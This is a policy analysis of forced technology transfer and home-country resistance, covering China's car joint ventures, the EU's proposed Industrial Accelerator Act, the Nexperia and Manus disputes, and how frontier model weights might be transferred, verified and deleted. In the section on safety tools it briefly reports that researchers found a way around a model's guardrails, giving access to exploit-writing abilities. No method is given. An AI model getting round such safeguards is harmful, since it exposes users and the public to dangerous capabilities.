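China removed the foreign-ownership limit for passenger cars in 2022. BMW then raised its stake in its venture with Brilliance from 50% to 75%. Bai and colleagues expected the change to do little harm to Chinese carmakers, because the quality gap was already small by 2014 and workers and suppliers would continue to spread knowledge. They add that foreign companies may bring better technology if they hold a majority stake and can protect that technology. They can't test this with their data, which cover only the cars that foreign companies chose to make under the old rules.

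### Conditions under which knowledge moved

Domestic companies could learn only if they were able to use what they saw. China made only 2,600 passenger vehicles in 1978, and it learned little from its early joint ventures. Learning became visible after the Chinese partners had research centres, local suppliers and brands of their own. India's engineers already had relevant experience, so they could design computers around imported components soon after these became available. GM's failure to copy Toyota suggests that technical ability isn't enough if a company can't change how it organises its work.

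A large market gave foreign companies a reason to accept the terms. Annual sales of new passenger vehicles in China rose from 850,000 in 2001 to 24.7 million in 2017, so a carmaker that stayed away gave up many potential sales. IBM, by contrast, could leave India at almost no immediate cost. But India's success with ICL and Burroughs shows that competition among foreign suppliers can partly make up for a small market.

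Local firms also learned more when the foreign owner stayed for a long time. In the Chinese car industry, the similarity between partners took years to appear and grew as the joint venture produced more cars. India kept IBM's former employees and their skills, but it could not learn from IBM's later products. A transfer deadline could weaken this learning, because an owner that expects to leave has less reason to introduce new technology.

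### The EU's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act

In March 2026, the European Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act that would set several conditions for foreign manufacturers, including a 49% cap on ownership. Many people see the proposal as a response to China's joint-venture rules, according to Banker's *Пекин предупреди ЕС за "контрамерки" на 27 април* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

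The conditions would apply to large investments in batteries, electric vehicles, solar technology and critical raw materials, including new factories and purchases of existing companies. They would cover only investors whose home country has more than 40% of the world's capacity in the sector, so they would mainly affect Chinese companies. The Commission's version exempts investments covered by EU trade agreements, investments in services and purely financial holdings.

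Mondaq's *EU Industrial Accelerator Act Introduces New Conditions For Strategic Foreign Investments* lists six conditions. An investor would have to meet at least four of them, including the one on staffing.

| Condition | What the investor must do |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Hold no more than 49% of the European company or asset |
| Joint venture | Work with European partners that take part in management and technology transfer, and hold no more than 49% |
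| Licensing | License relevant patents and know-how to the European business |
| Research | Spend at least 1% of annual revenue on research in the EU |
| Staffing | Have EU workers make up at least half the workforce, in all job categories |
| Supply chain | Publish a plan to strengthen European suppliers and give them priority |

The 49% limit is therefore optional in the Commission's version, and a Chinese battery company could own all of its European factory if it met the conditions on licensing, research, staffing and supply chains. These conditions fit the evidence from China fairly well, since workers and suppliers spread knowledge there, but their effect would depend on the details. A factory with €500 million in annual revenue would have to spend only €5 million on research, and a company could hire Europeans at every level without giving them access to its most advanced work.

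Lawyers disagree about who would own new technology. Mondaq's *The Industrial Accelerator Act, A Proposed New FDI Framework* says the European company would own everything developed during the investment, while Mondaq's *EU Industrial Accelerator Act* says the two sides would share what they developed together. The answer could determine whether a foreign company brings its engineers to Europe or keeps new work at home.

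Three members of the European Parliament drafted much stricter terms in September. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, their draft would require investors to meet all six conditions, which would make the 49% limit compulsory. It would also lower the threshold from €100 million to €50 million and stop companies from avoiding the rules by investing through a subsidiary in a country with an EU trade agreement. The firm says most companies refuse to license technology to a business they don't control. If so, the stricter terms could keep out the companies whose knowledge Europe wants.

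The draft would let the Commission add other sectors later, such as nuclear fuel technology, but Mondaq's *The EU Industrial Accelerator Act* notes that the draft excludes AI, other digital technologies, quantum technologies and semiconductors.

The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, has reportedly also broadened and tightened the investment rules, though the details aren't clear. Its main public dispute is over another part of the Act, which favours European products in government contracts and subsidies. *EU split over partners in 'Made in Europe' rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that ministers were still divided on 3 December over which trading partners' products should qualify. Ireland, which chairs the Council, wants governments to agree on a negotiating position on 9 December.

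Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, according to Fakti.bg's *EP to vote in December on “Made in Europe”* (2026). If both institutions adopt positions, they will still have to negotiate a common text. The investment rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

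## When the owner's home country resists

In April 2026 China threatened the EU with countermeasures over the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act. It had used such measures the year before, when it banned exports from the chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese factories four days after the Dutch government intervened at the company. Carmakers soon ran short of parts.

### What a home government can do

A home country can withhold something the asset or the host country needs. In 1951, after Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry, Britain banned sugar and steel exports to Iran and restricted Iran's use of sterling. More narrowly, a home country can ban exports of a single component, or require the owner to get a licence before handing technology to foreigners.

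Courts in the home country can freeze property there and forbid a sale. The host country's courts may ignore such an order, but those with staff or assets in the home country can't easily do so.

Some governments retaliate by seizing property. Germany took control of several Russian-owned energy companies in 2022. In April 2023, Russia put the Russian power businesses of Germany's Uniper and Finland's Fortum under temporary state management.

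Tariffs affect industries unrelated to the asset, so governments can trade them for concessions. In March 2025 President Trump suggested he might lower tariffs on China to win its approval for a sale of TikTok. He raised them sharply in early April and later said that China had backed out of a nearly finished deal because of them.

The owner can also bring a treaty claim against the host country, though this is slower than an export ban.

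### Two interventions at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, for cars and household electronics. Its European factories produce wafers, the silicon discs that contain the chips. A plant in Dongguan, in southern China, turned many of these wafers into finished chips. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025) put the plant's share at about half of Nexperia's volume before the dispute. The head of the Chinese business put it at about 70% of shipments in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

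From 2023 Nexperia held talks with the Dutch economic affairs ministry about recognition as a Dutch chipmaker. According to the law firm CMS, they agreed on ways to protect Nexperia's know-how, and the ministry later concluded that the company was not keeping its promises. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist, which included Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech.

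The next day the Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, issued his one-year freeze order under the Goods Availability Act. The order did not affect Wingtech's shares or voting rights.

Wingtech lost its voting majority on 7 October, in the directors' separate case before the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam. After an emergency hearing, the court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, placed all but one of the shares with an administrator, and appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Yuching, a Wingtech subsidiary, still owns the shares and has for now lost only its majority of the votes. The remaining share lets Yuching attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

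The two governments disagree about how separate these interventions were. The Dutch government describes the court case as a regular procedure under company law, and the court says the minister's order played no role in its February 2026 decision. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, says the Dutch ministry "pushed" the court to rule against Wingtech. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on 26 November 2025. According to Just Auto, Wingtech complained about the state's role and said the court had made its first decisions in a single day without hearing the company.

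Because of this separation, Karremans could suspend his own order as part of a diplomatic settlement, but he could not tell the court to give Wingtech its votes back.

### The export ban and the car factories

On 4 October MOFCOM banned Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips and partly finished parts, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), dated 14 October. European wafers already sent to Dongguan could no longer be exported back to Europe as chips.

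The chips are cheap, but a car needs many of them, and a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it. Honda and others stopped making some models, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the ban stalled European production lines for several weeks.

A payment dispute inside the company made the shortage worse. Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October, telling customers in a letter that local managers had not paid for them (Malay Mail, 2025). By then, the Chinese business had sent its own customers a letter saying that it operated independently (SemiMedia, *Nexperia China affirms autonomous operation, emphasises supply chain commitment*, 2025).

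Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and China agreed in a trade deal with the United States to let Nexperia's exports resume. The Netherlands was not a party to that deal. On 19 November, after two days of talks between Dutch and Chinese officials in Beijing, Karremans suspended his order, which had lasted 50 days. Nexperia must still tell the minister when it moves production equipment or knowledge between its sites, according to Loyens & Loeff.

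Karremans called the suspension a constructive step and said he was positive about China's measures to restore supplies. MOFCOM called it "a first step in the right direction" but wanted the order withdrawn completely and named the court ruling as a key obstacle. In December it again demanded that the order be withdrawn, according to Xinhua's *China urges Netherlands to revoke administrative order concerning Nexperia* (2025).

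The timing suggests that the export ban worked, but the minister, Karremans, also risked less by giving up his order than if it had been the only protection. He said he no longer feared that Nexperia would move its headquarters, and the court had already suspended the man whose plans had worried him.

### The Chinese factories leave the group

Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen owns all or nearly all of the shares in its Chinese subsidiaries, which would normally let it replace their managers. In China, however, a company's official seal authenticates its contracts and filings, so whoever holds the seal can act for the company. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (19 November 2025) accuses the local managers of taking the seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them.

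The managers also separated the computer systems. According to Nexperia (2026), they set up new email addresses and moved more than 100 computers and other devices to a different network. Nexperia China said in March 2026 that headquarters had cut its IT access and that it could not resume production. Headquarters replied that it had taken protective measures but had not locked any manufacturing systems.

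On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber kept its earlier measures in place and ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run. It found signs that Zhang had handled a conflict of interest carelessly and, under the threat of American sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. Nexperia welcomed the ruling. Wingtech expressed "profound disappointment", according to Global Times' *Wingtech expresses strong dissatisfaction with Amsterdam Enterprise Chamber's latest ruling* (2026).

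Each side has since tried to replace the half of the business it lost. Headquarters is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and paying other manufacturers to package chips. The Chinese business found domestic wafer suppliers and announced in March that it was making chips on its own. As these replacements grow, each side can do less harm to the other by withholding supplies and has less reason to reunite.

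The split has been costly for both Nexperia and Wingtech. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts as of 1 October 2025. Its revenue for the year fell only 1%, to $2.04 billion, but three of the four quarters came before the split, so this figure doesn't show how well Nexperia has managed without them. Wingtech's sales fell by more than 90% in the first half of 2026. Its auditor could not verify 57% of its assets, most of them in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech can't access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

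The Dutch court's decision about who ran Nexperia took effect at the head office but not at the factories in China. Dutch banks, officials and employees accepted it, but the Chinese managers did not, and no Chinese authority made them. A year later, headquarters still could not get financial information from its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

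The Dutch intervention was an emergency measure, with no date for a transfer and no buyer. A government that announced a transfer years ahead could help build packaging plants outside the owner's home country before it took place. But the owner would also have time to move production and technology home, which Karremans said he was trying to prevent.

### Rival court orders

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion. It sued under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that Wingtech wanted the defendants either to reverse the Dutch measures or to hand over all of Nexperia's main Dutch company for free. The second demand comes close to a counter-seizure, although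 it was made by a company rather than a government, and the court has not yet tried the case.

Chinese and Dutch courts then issued conflicting orders.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August, when Wingtech received it | Dongguan | Froze holdings worth 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029 |
| 2 November | The Hague | Barred Nexperia China from using, within the EU, a Chinese judgment that would limit Nexperia's enforcement of its patents and trademarks |
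| 2 November, when Wingtech received it | Dongguan | Barred six defendants from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, or disposing of certain intellectual property |
| 11 November | Enterprise Chamber, Amsterdam | Told Wingtech to withdraw two claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business |

The August freeze has little effect on daily operations. Nexperia (2026) called such orders routine and said it had no control over the subsidiaries anyway. But Tom's Hardware points out that a settlement dividing up the Chinese business can't close before August 2029 unless the Dongguan court lifts the freeze. The November order also covers shares in the Dutch company. Wingtech warned that anyone who helps violate the Chinese orders may be liable under Chinese law, which could discourage a buyer that does business in China.

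On 3 November Nexperia announced a lawsuit in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese subsidiaries. It estimates its damages at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). According to Wingtech, as reported by The Standard, Nexperia alleges that the defendants broke internal agreements and built a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects all the allegations.

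The Enterprise Chamber's November order set fines for most violations at €5 million each or per day, up to a total of €300 million, according to Wingtech's filing. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech had seven days to drop its demands for free shares and for the court to cancel the investigation. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, Global Times reported. The fines may still matter because Wingtech owns Nexperia, a very valuable asset within reach of Dutch courts.

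The court also allowed its appointed officials to look for investors to take a majority or minority stake. According to Wingtech, the officials had already proposed a structure called "Two Circles", in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. Wingtech rejected the proposal as expropriation.

The officials say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership and are not preparing a majority sale. They also say that returning control to Wingtech could threaten Nexperia's survival because of export controls in several countries. That argument would apply as long as the export controls remain, so a temporary loss of voting rights could lead to a permanent transfer. The Dutch government would then have achieved much the same result as a forced sale without ordering one.

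### Wingtech's treaty claim

Wingtech gave the Dutch government notice of a dispute on 15 October 2025, which started a six-month period for settlement talks. It later said it would seek more than $8 billion in arbitration under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026). The claim is about four times Nexperia's annual revenue.

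Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, a legal analysis of the minister's order, doubts that the order amounted to expropriation. Wingtech would have to show that the order substantially deprived it of control, but the minister had not yet used the order to block a particular decision. A claim of unfair treatment might be easier to prove, because the government applied a law meant for war and similar emergencies to a dispute over a company's management. Even so, tribunals usually require more than a breach of domestic law.

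The treaty has no security exception, so the Netherlands would have to rely on the general defence of necessity. It would need to prove that it faced a grave and imminent danger and had no less restrictive option. China's export ban could help prove the danger, since it showed how much European industry depended on the Dongguan plant. But the ban weakens the claim that there was no less restrictive option, because the Dutch order did not remove that dependence.

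The court, not the minister's order, took away Wingtech's votes. A state is responsible for its courts under international law, but tribunals are reluctant to overrule an ordinary court decision unless the proceedings were seriously unfair. Both sides therefore care whether the ministry influenced the court.

### Export licences as a veto

China can also prevent a forced sale by blocking the technology's export. Its catalogue of controlled technologies, first published in 2001, separates prohibited technologies, which companies can't export, from restricted ones, which they need a licence to export. China's export regulations require a seller of restricted technology to get preliminary approval before starting serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, and a licence after the two sides sign a contract.

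In August 2020, soon after Trump first threatened to ban TikTok, China added 23 items to the restricted list, according to Qu and Feng. One was "personalized information service technology based on data analysis", which covers recommendation algorithms like TikTok's. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in DW's *New law could give China control of TikTok sale*, said a sale could require ByteDance to send code abroad or give the buyer rights to use it, either of which would need a licence.

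China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said in 2023 that a sale of TikTok "involves technology export" (CGTN, *MOFCOM*, 2023). It repeated in April 2025 that such exports needed approval (Fan and Zhong, *TikTok not bargaining chip, experts say*, 2025).

TikTok's distributors faced penalties under American law if ByteDance did not sell. But ByteDance, which is based in Beijing, could hardly ignore the penalties it faced under Chinese law if it exported the algorithm without a licence. It eventually made a deal that China approved. It's hard to know how much China's power to veto a deal changed the result, since ByteDance did not want to give up the algorithm anyway.

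The home country can veto the transfer only of what it still controls. Nexperia, for example, could sell the Newport chip factory without taking anything out of China. Refusing a licence can prevent the host country from getting the technology along with the business, but it can't stop the host country from banning a product.

### The October 2026 draft on AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, including 23 related to AI. The ministries took comments until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright prohibitions and 26 restrictions. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large AI model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any of three tests:

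- Its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same as weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

By 20 October, the largest Chinese training runs had reached only about a fifth of the first threshold, but four Chinese models had passed the second. The third could cover many more models, because the draft does not name a ranking body. According to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the draft would ban exports of AI agents designed for defence and other highly sensitive settings, and of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data.

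The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the curbs would exempt technology already in the public domain. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a provider using its own servers might get a licence automatically. China's Ministry of Commerce says the curbs are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

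The registration requirement already applies. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, even if the export has already begun. Registration is also required when a foreign entity becomes the technology's owner or "actual controller". Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), said this could affect cross-border acquisitions.

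ChinaTalk links this rule to Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. In December 2025, the American company Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, but the parties had to reverse the deal after a Chinese security review. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence in future, even if the company has moved abroad.

The same rule could block a forced sale. Suppose a host country orders a Chinese developer to sell 51% of a local subsidiary that holds the unpublished weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model. The buyers would gain control of restricted technology, so under the draft the developer would need a Chinese licence. If China refused, the developer could not obey both governments. It would probably obey China, which has power over its headquarters and most of its engineers.

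Host countries could meet similar resistance over American models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later lifted the restrictions. A government willing to stop foreigners from using a model would be even less likely to let a foreign buyer take the weights.

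## Could control of frontier model weights be transferred on a schedule?

By early December 2026, no government had publicly proposed a timed transfer of frontier model weights. The nearest completed case is that of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks. Meta bought Manus in December 2025, and China made Meta give it up within nine months.

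### How Meta bought and lost Manus

Manus started in Wuhan and Beijing and became famous in March 2025 for an agent that could research markets, write software and analyse data. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December. The companies did not publish the terms, but Global Times cites a Reuters estimate of about $2 billion.

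In March 2026 Chinese officials called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing. The officials then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investments prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. The decision was a single sentence of 54 Chinese characters and gave no reasons.

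O'Melveny notes that China had never before used its 2021 review rules to undo a completed deal. Export controls and data rules could restrict what left the country, but they gave officials no power over who owned Manus. A competition-law case would have been slow and required evidence and a published explanation. The decision referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which the firm reads as a sign that officials were focused on the Chinese business behind the Singapore headquarters.

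By then Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team, and investors such as Tencent had received their money (Fortune, 2026). China gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. At the start of June, Meta cut off Manus's staff from its internal data. In an internal memo, Meta told its own employees to start nothing new on Manus and to move their existing projects to Meta's systems, according to Stan's (2026) *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.

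The founders had tried to raise $1 billion to buy Manus back. Tencent, ZhenFund, Sequoia China and other earlier shareholders eventually bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Meta had paid roughly the same amount, so the two sides avoided the usual argument over valuation. The buyers had also recently received a share of Meta's money, which gave them the capital for the purchase.

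Separating the data disrupted the service. Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete everything certain users had created since the day Meta bought the company. Those users lost access to their accounts on 23 and 24 August. They could save a copy of their work beforehand and restore it starting on 25 August. Manus said that rules in "specific jurisdictions" required the deletion, without naming them.

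Manus became independent again on 1 September, 127 days after the order. It did not disclose who owned its shares or how it and Meta had divided the intellectual property (晓静, 2026, *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司*). Later that month, its two founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to The Standard. A press estimate cited in an AFP report carried by Boursorama valued the company at $4 billion, twice Meta's purchase price.

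Singapore did not resist the order, although Manus had its headquarters there. Chee Hong Tat, a Singaporean minister, said in July that China had broken no local law and that a technology company's home government decides whether the company may move away (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

### Why Manus is a weak precedent for weights

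The Manus case shows that a government can separate an AI company from its owner in a few months, even after the two have begun to merge. But Manus had no frontier model to hand over. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), by the company's chief scientist, explains that the founders considered training their own model but decided to build on other companies' frontier models.

The Manus agent works in a loop. It sends a model the user's request and a record of the work so far. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page, and Manus's software carries it out and adds the result to the record. A typical task takes about 50 such actions. Manus put much of its own work into deciding what the record should contain and how to process it cheaply.

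The separation therefore moved staff, software, customers and data. Manus could keep using other companies' models, and neither side had to hand over a frontier model's weights or prove that it had kept no copy.

Even so, it is hard to tell whether Meta gave up everything. Its engineers had worked alongside Manus's for months, and a deletion order can't remove what they learned. Ji had also already published several of Manus's main techniques in July 2025. Meta now has a personal agent called Muse, which the AFP report compares with one of Manus's new products, but nothing public suggests that Muse contains Manus's code.

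China also had an advantage that few host countries would share, because two of the founders were in Beijing. If a host country wanted an American laboratory's weights, the founders, engineers and main servers would probably all be in the United States.

### The steps of a weight transfer

An order requiring a foreign developer to transfer a model to a domestic company must first identify which files to transfer. Developers keep several versions of a model, including the one produced by the main training run, later ones trained to refuse dangerous requests, and compressed ones that cost less to run. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as essentially its more restricted model, Mythos, with guardrails for public use. If an order named only Fable 5, lawyers could argue for months over whether the domestic company should also receive Mythos.

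Delivering the files is easy by comparison. They take up about two terabytes, which an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours. The seller can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the files changes, and the buyer can check that the received files produce the same code. A matching hash shows that the files arrived intact, but not that they belong to the model the seller offers its own customers. The buyer could check that by asking both models the same few thousand questions and comparing the answers.

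The buyer then needs software to run the model. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them, and processing users' requests would take more memory. The software has to divide the model among the chips and keep them all busy, and developers adapt it closely to their own hardware. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, so a buyer with Nvidia chips would have to rewrite some of Google's code. Without good software, the model would still give the right answers, but it would be slow and expensive to run.

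The safety tools are separate from the weights too. They include filters that check requests and answers, systems that look for misuse, and records of how people have got around the safeguards, and they all need to be kept up to date. In June 2026 an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around Anthropic's guardrails that gave access to abilities such as writing code that exploits unknown software flaws, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. A new owner would have to handle a discovery like that itself, perhaps in its first week.

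Experienced staff could help, but they may not want to move, and their government may not let them. Since 1 July 2026, Chinese rules have banned companies from transferring technology indirectly by sending technical staff abroad, giving technical help or running cross-border training, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *'Startup' de IA Manus retoma operações autónomas após veto chinês*. Those are the main ways a seller would normally teach a buyer to run a complicated system.

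Finally, the seller has to show that it kept no copy.

### Proving that the seller kept nothing

After Nexperia sold the Newport chip factory, it could no longer make chips there. A developer that delivers its weights still has them, so it must delete every copy and convince the buyer that it has. Copies may be in backup storage, on test machines, on a portable drive or in cloud companies' data centres.

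Several methods can provide part of the proof:

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | Executives declare that the company has deleted every copy, and face penalties if they lie | Copies they don't know about or choose to hide |
| Audit | Inspectors search storage systems and records of who copied what | Copies outside those systems |
| Proof of erasure | Inspectors make a device overwrite its whole memory | Copies on any other device |
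| Destroying the key | The company stores the weights only in encrypted form, then destroys the key | Unencrypted copies and copies of the key |

The US order against HieFo relied on a certificate, backed by the possibility of an audit. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach to AI models in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures and confirm the deletion in writing.

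In 2010, the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a stricter test for small devices. An inspector fills a device's memory with random data, then requests a response that the device can compute only if it still holds all of that data. Because random data can't be compressed, the device has no room left for anything else. The test can show that a known drive no longer holds the weights, but a frontier developer uses many thousands of drives, and the inspector would have to be certain of having seen them all.

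The last step is the hardest because the buyer has to establish that no other copy of the weights exists on any computer in the world. It can test each earlier step by checking that something is present and works.

Fear of getting caught would still deter some cheating. A company that publicly sold access to a model it claimed to have deleted would risk discovery, because outsiders could compare the model's answers with those of the buyer's copy. They would be much less likely to notice a copy that the company used only in its own research.

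Even an honest seller would keep its training data, its code and most of its researchers, and could train a similar model. Before the deadline, it could also train a new model on the old one's answers, a method known as distillation. An order could forbid this, but officials would have to examine how the seller made every later model, which would mean regulating its whole research programme.

Manus had an easier task because nobody wanted every copy of its users' data deleted. The company gave users a tool to save copies before it deleted the originals.

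A buyer of weights should therefore expect to possess them without having exclusive control. Possession may be enough for a country worried about security of supply, because its hospitals and ministries could go on using the model if the developer withdrew its service. It is worth less to a country that wants revenue, because two companies selling access to an identical model would compete on price until neither earned much more than it cost to run the chips. If the host country fears what a foreign government could do with the model, receiving a copy does not reduce that risk.

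### How quickly the weights lose their value

A copper mine handed over after ten years still has copper in it, but the value of model weights depends largely on their lead over models that anyone can download for free, and in 2026 that lead was short. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* collects several results, two of them from CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models.

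| Date in 2026 | Chinese model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier |
| July | GLM-5.2 | CAISI judged it comparable overall to Opus 4.6, an American model about six months older |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | It topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |

GLM-5.2's weights were free to download from mid-June, and Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, promised to publish its weights by 27 July.

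HieFo had 180 days to sell its chip business. If a developer had the same time to hand over the world's best model, and free models were six to eight months behind, the buyer would have a lead of about two months at most. A few months of delay, which is common in such cases, would eliminate that lead.

These estimates are rough. A coding leaderboard measures one kind of work, and a free model can match an older American one on average but do worse at the task a government cares about. The lead would also last longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. A government that doesn't trust Chinese models might value an older American one for that reason alone.

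A ten-year timetable would not work for a particular model, even allowing for any plausible error in the figures. A timetable that ended in 2026 would have begun in 2016, a year before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Models can lose their value quickly. Before Manus, Ji ran a start-up that trained its own models to extract information from text, and the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-3 made those models irrelevant "overnight".

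A timetable that transfers control in steps has another problem, because a model doesn't work with only 30% of its weights. The steps would have to apply to shares in the company that holds the weights, and until the last step the foreign parent could still decide what happened to them.

Alternatively, the law could require the developer to hand over each model two years after its release. This would be easier for the developer to accept, since it would have earned most of its money from the model by then. But at the 2026 pace of progress, the host country would regularly receive models well over a year behind the best free ones.

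### What a host gets without later versions

If the order covers only existing weights, the host country gets a working model but no later versions. Its engineers can run the model on computers with no internet connection, train it further on local documents and examine it for hidden faults. The model may remain good enough for years for tasks such as translating letters or summarising court files.

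The transferred model would have no information about events after its training unless the new owner supplied that information or retrained the model. Attackers would keep finding ways around its safeguards, and the original developer would have no duty to help. The new owner could keep improving the model with its own researchers and chips. But the host country would then have its own AI developer, and that developer could have started from a free model without a legal fight.

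Ji compared progress in models to a rising tide and wanted Manus to be a boat, not a pillar stuck in the seabed. A company that rents access to models can switch to a better one. A country that has used up its political capital to obtain one set of weights is stuck with them as better models appear.

An order could therefore also demand every later version of the model. The developer would have to keep delivering models for years after it lost ownership. It could respond by training the next model in a different company, releasing it late in the host country or supplying a weaker version. To catch this, officials would need to know what the developer was training in its home country. The deliveries would also leave the buyer dependent on the old owner, which was the objection to ByteDance's licence for TikTok's algorithm.

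### Who can put pressure on whom

Many frontier models reach foreign customers over the internet from servers that the host country doesn't control. If the developer has few local staff and no local machines, the host can do little except fine it, stop customers from paying it or ban the service. These measures hurt the developer more in a larger market. IBM could afford to leave India because it earned so little there. The EU could make a much more serious threat than one medium-sized country.

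The developer can respond to a transfer order by withdrawing the service. Anthropic quickly withdrew two models in June 2026, although it was responding to an access restriction from its own government. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

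On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). After talks with the government, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

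At the G7 summit in June, French President Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access to American AI overnight, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. He was right that developers would lose customers in a shutdown, some of them to Chinese models. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a shutdown, but a government that sees a security risk may still order one.

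The shutdown is probably the best argument for a country to want the weights. A country with a complete copy of Fable 5 on its own computers could have kept using it through June. But the American government would surely have stopped delivery of the weights too. A transfer protects the host country only if it is finished before a dispute starts, and an announced deadline gives the home country time to prevent it.

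### American export rules on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a short-lived rule that required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule exempted published weights, along with private models less powerful than the best published one. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies produced with American chips. Officials thought no model had yet reached the threshold.

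The Trump administration did not enforce the rule. A new regulation on AI chips formally cancelled it, effective 19 November 2026, and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). So a developer no longer needs a licence merely because its model passed a computing threshold.

The US government can still act against one company by letter, as it did in June. It relied on two powers, one over new technologies essential to national security and one over exports that foreign military intelligence might obtain. It never published the letters in the official register. A host country planning a transfer could not look up whether the United States would allow it, and the answer could change within hours.

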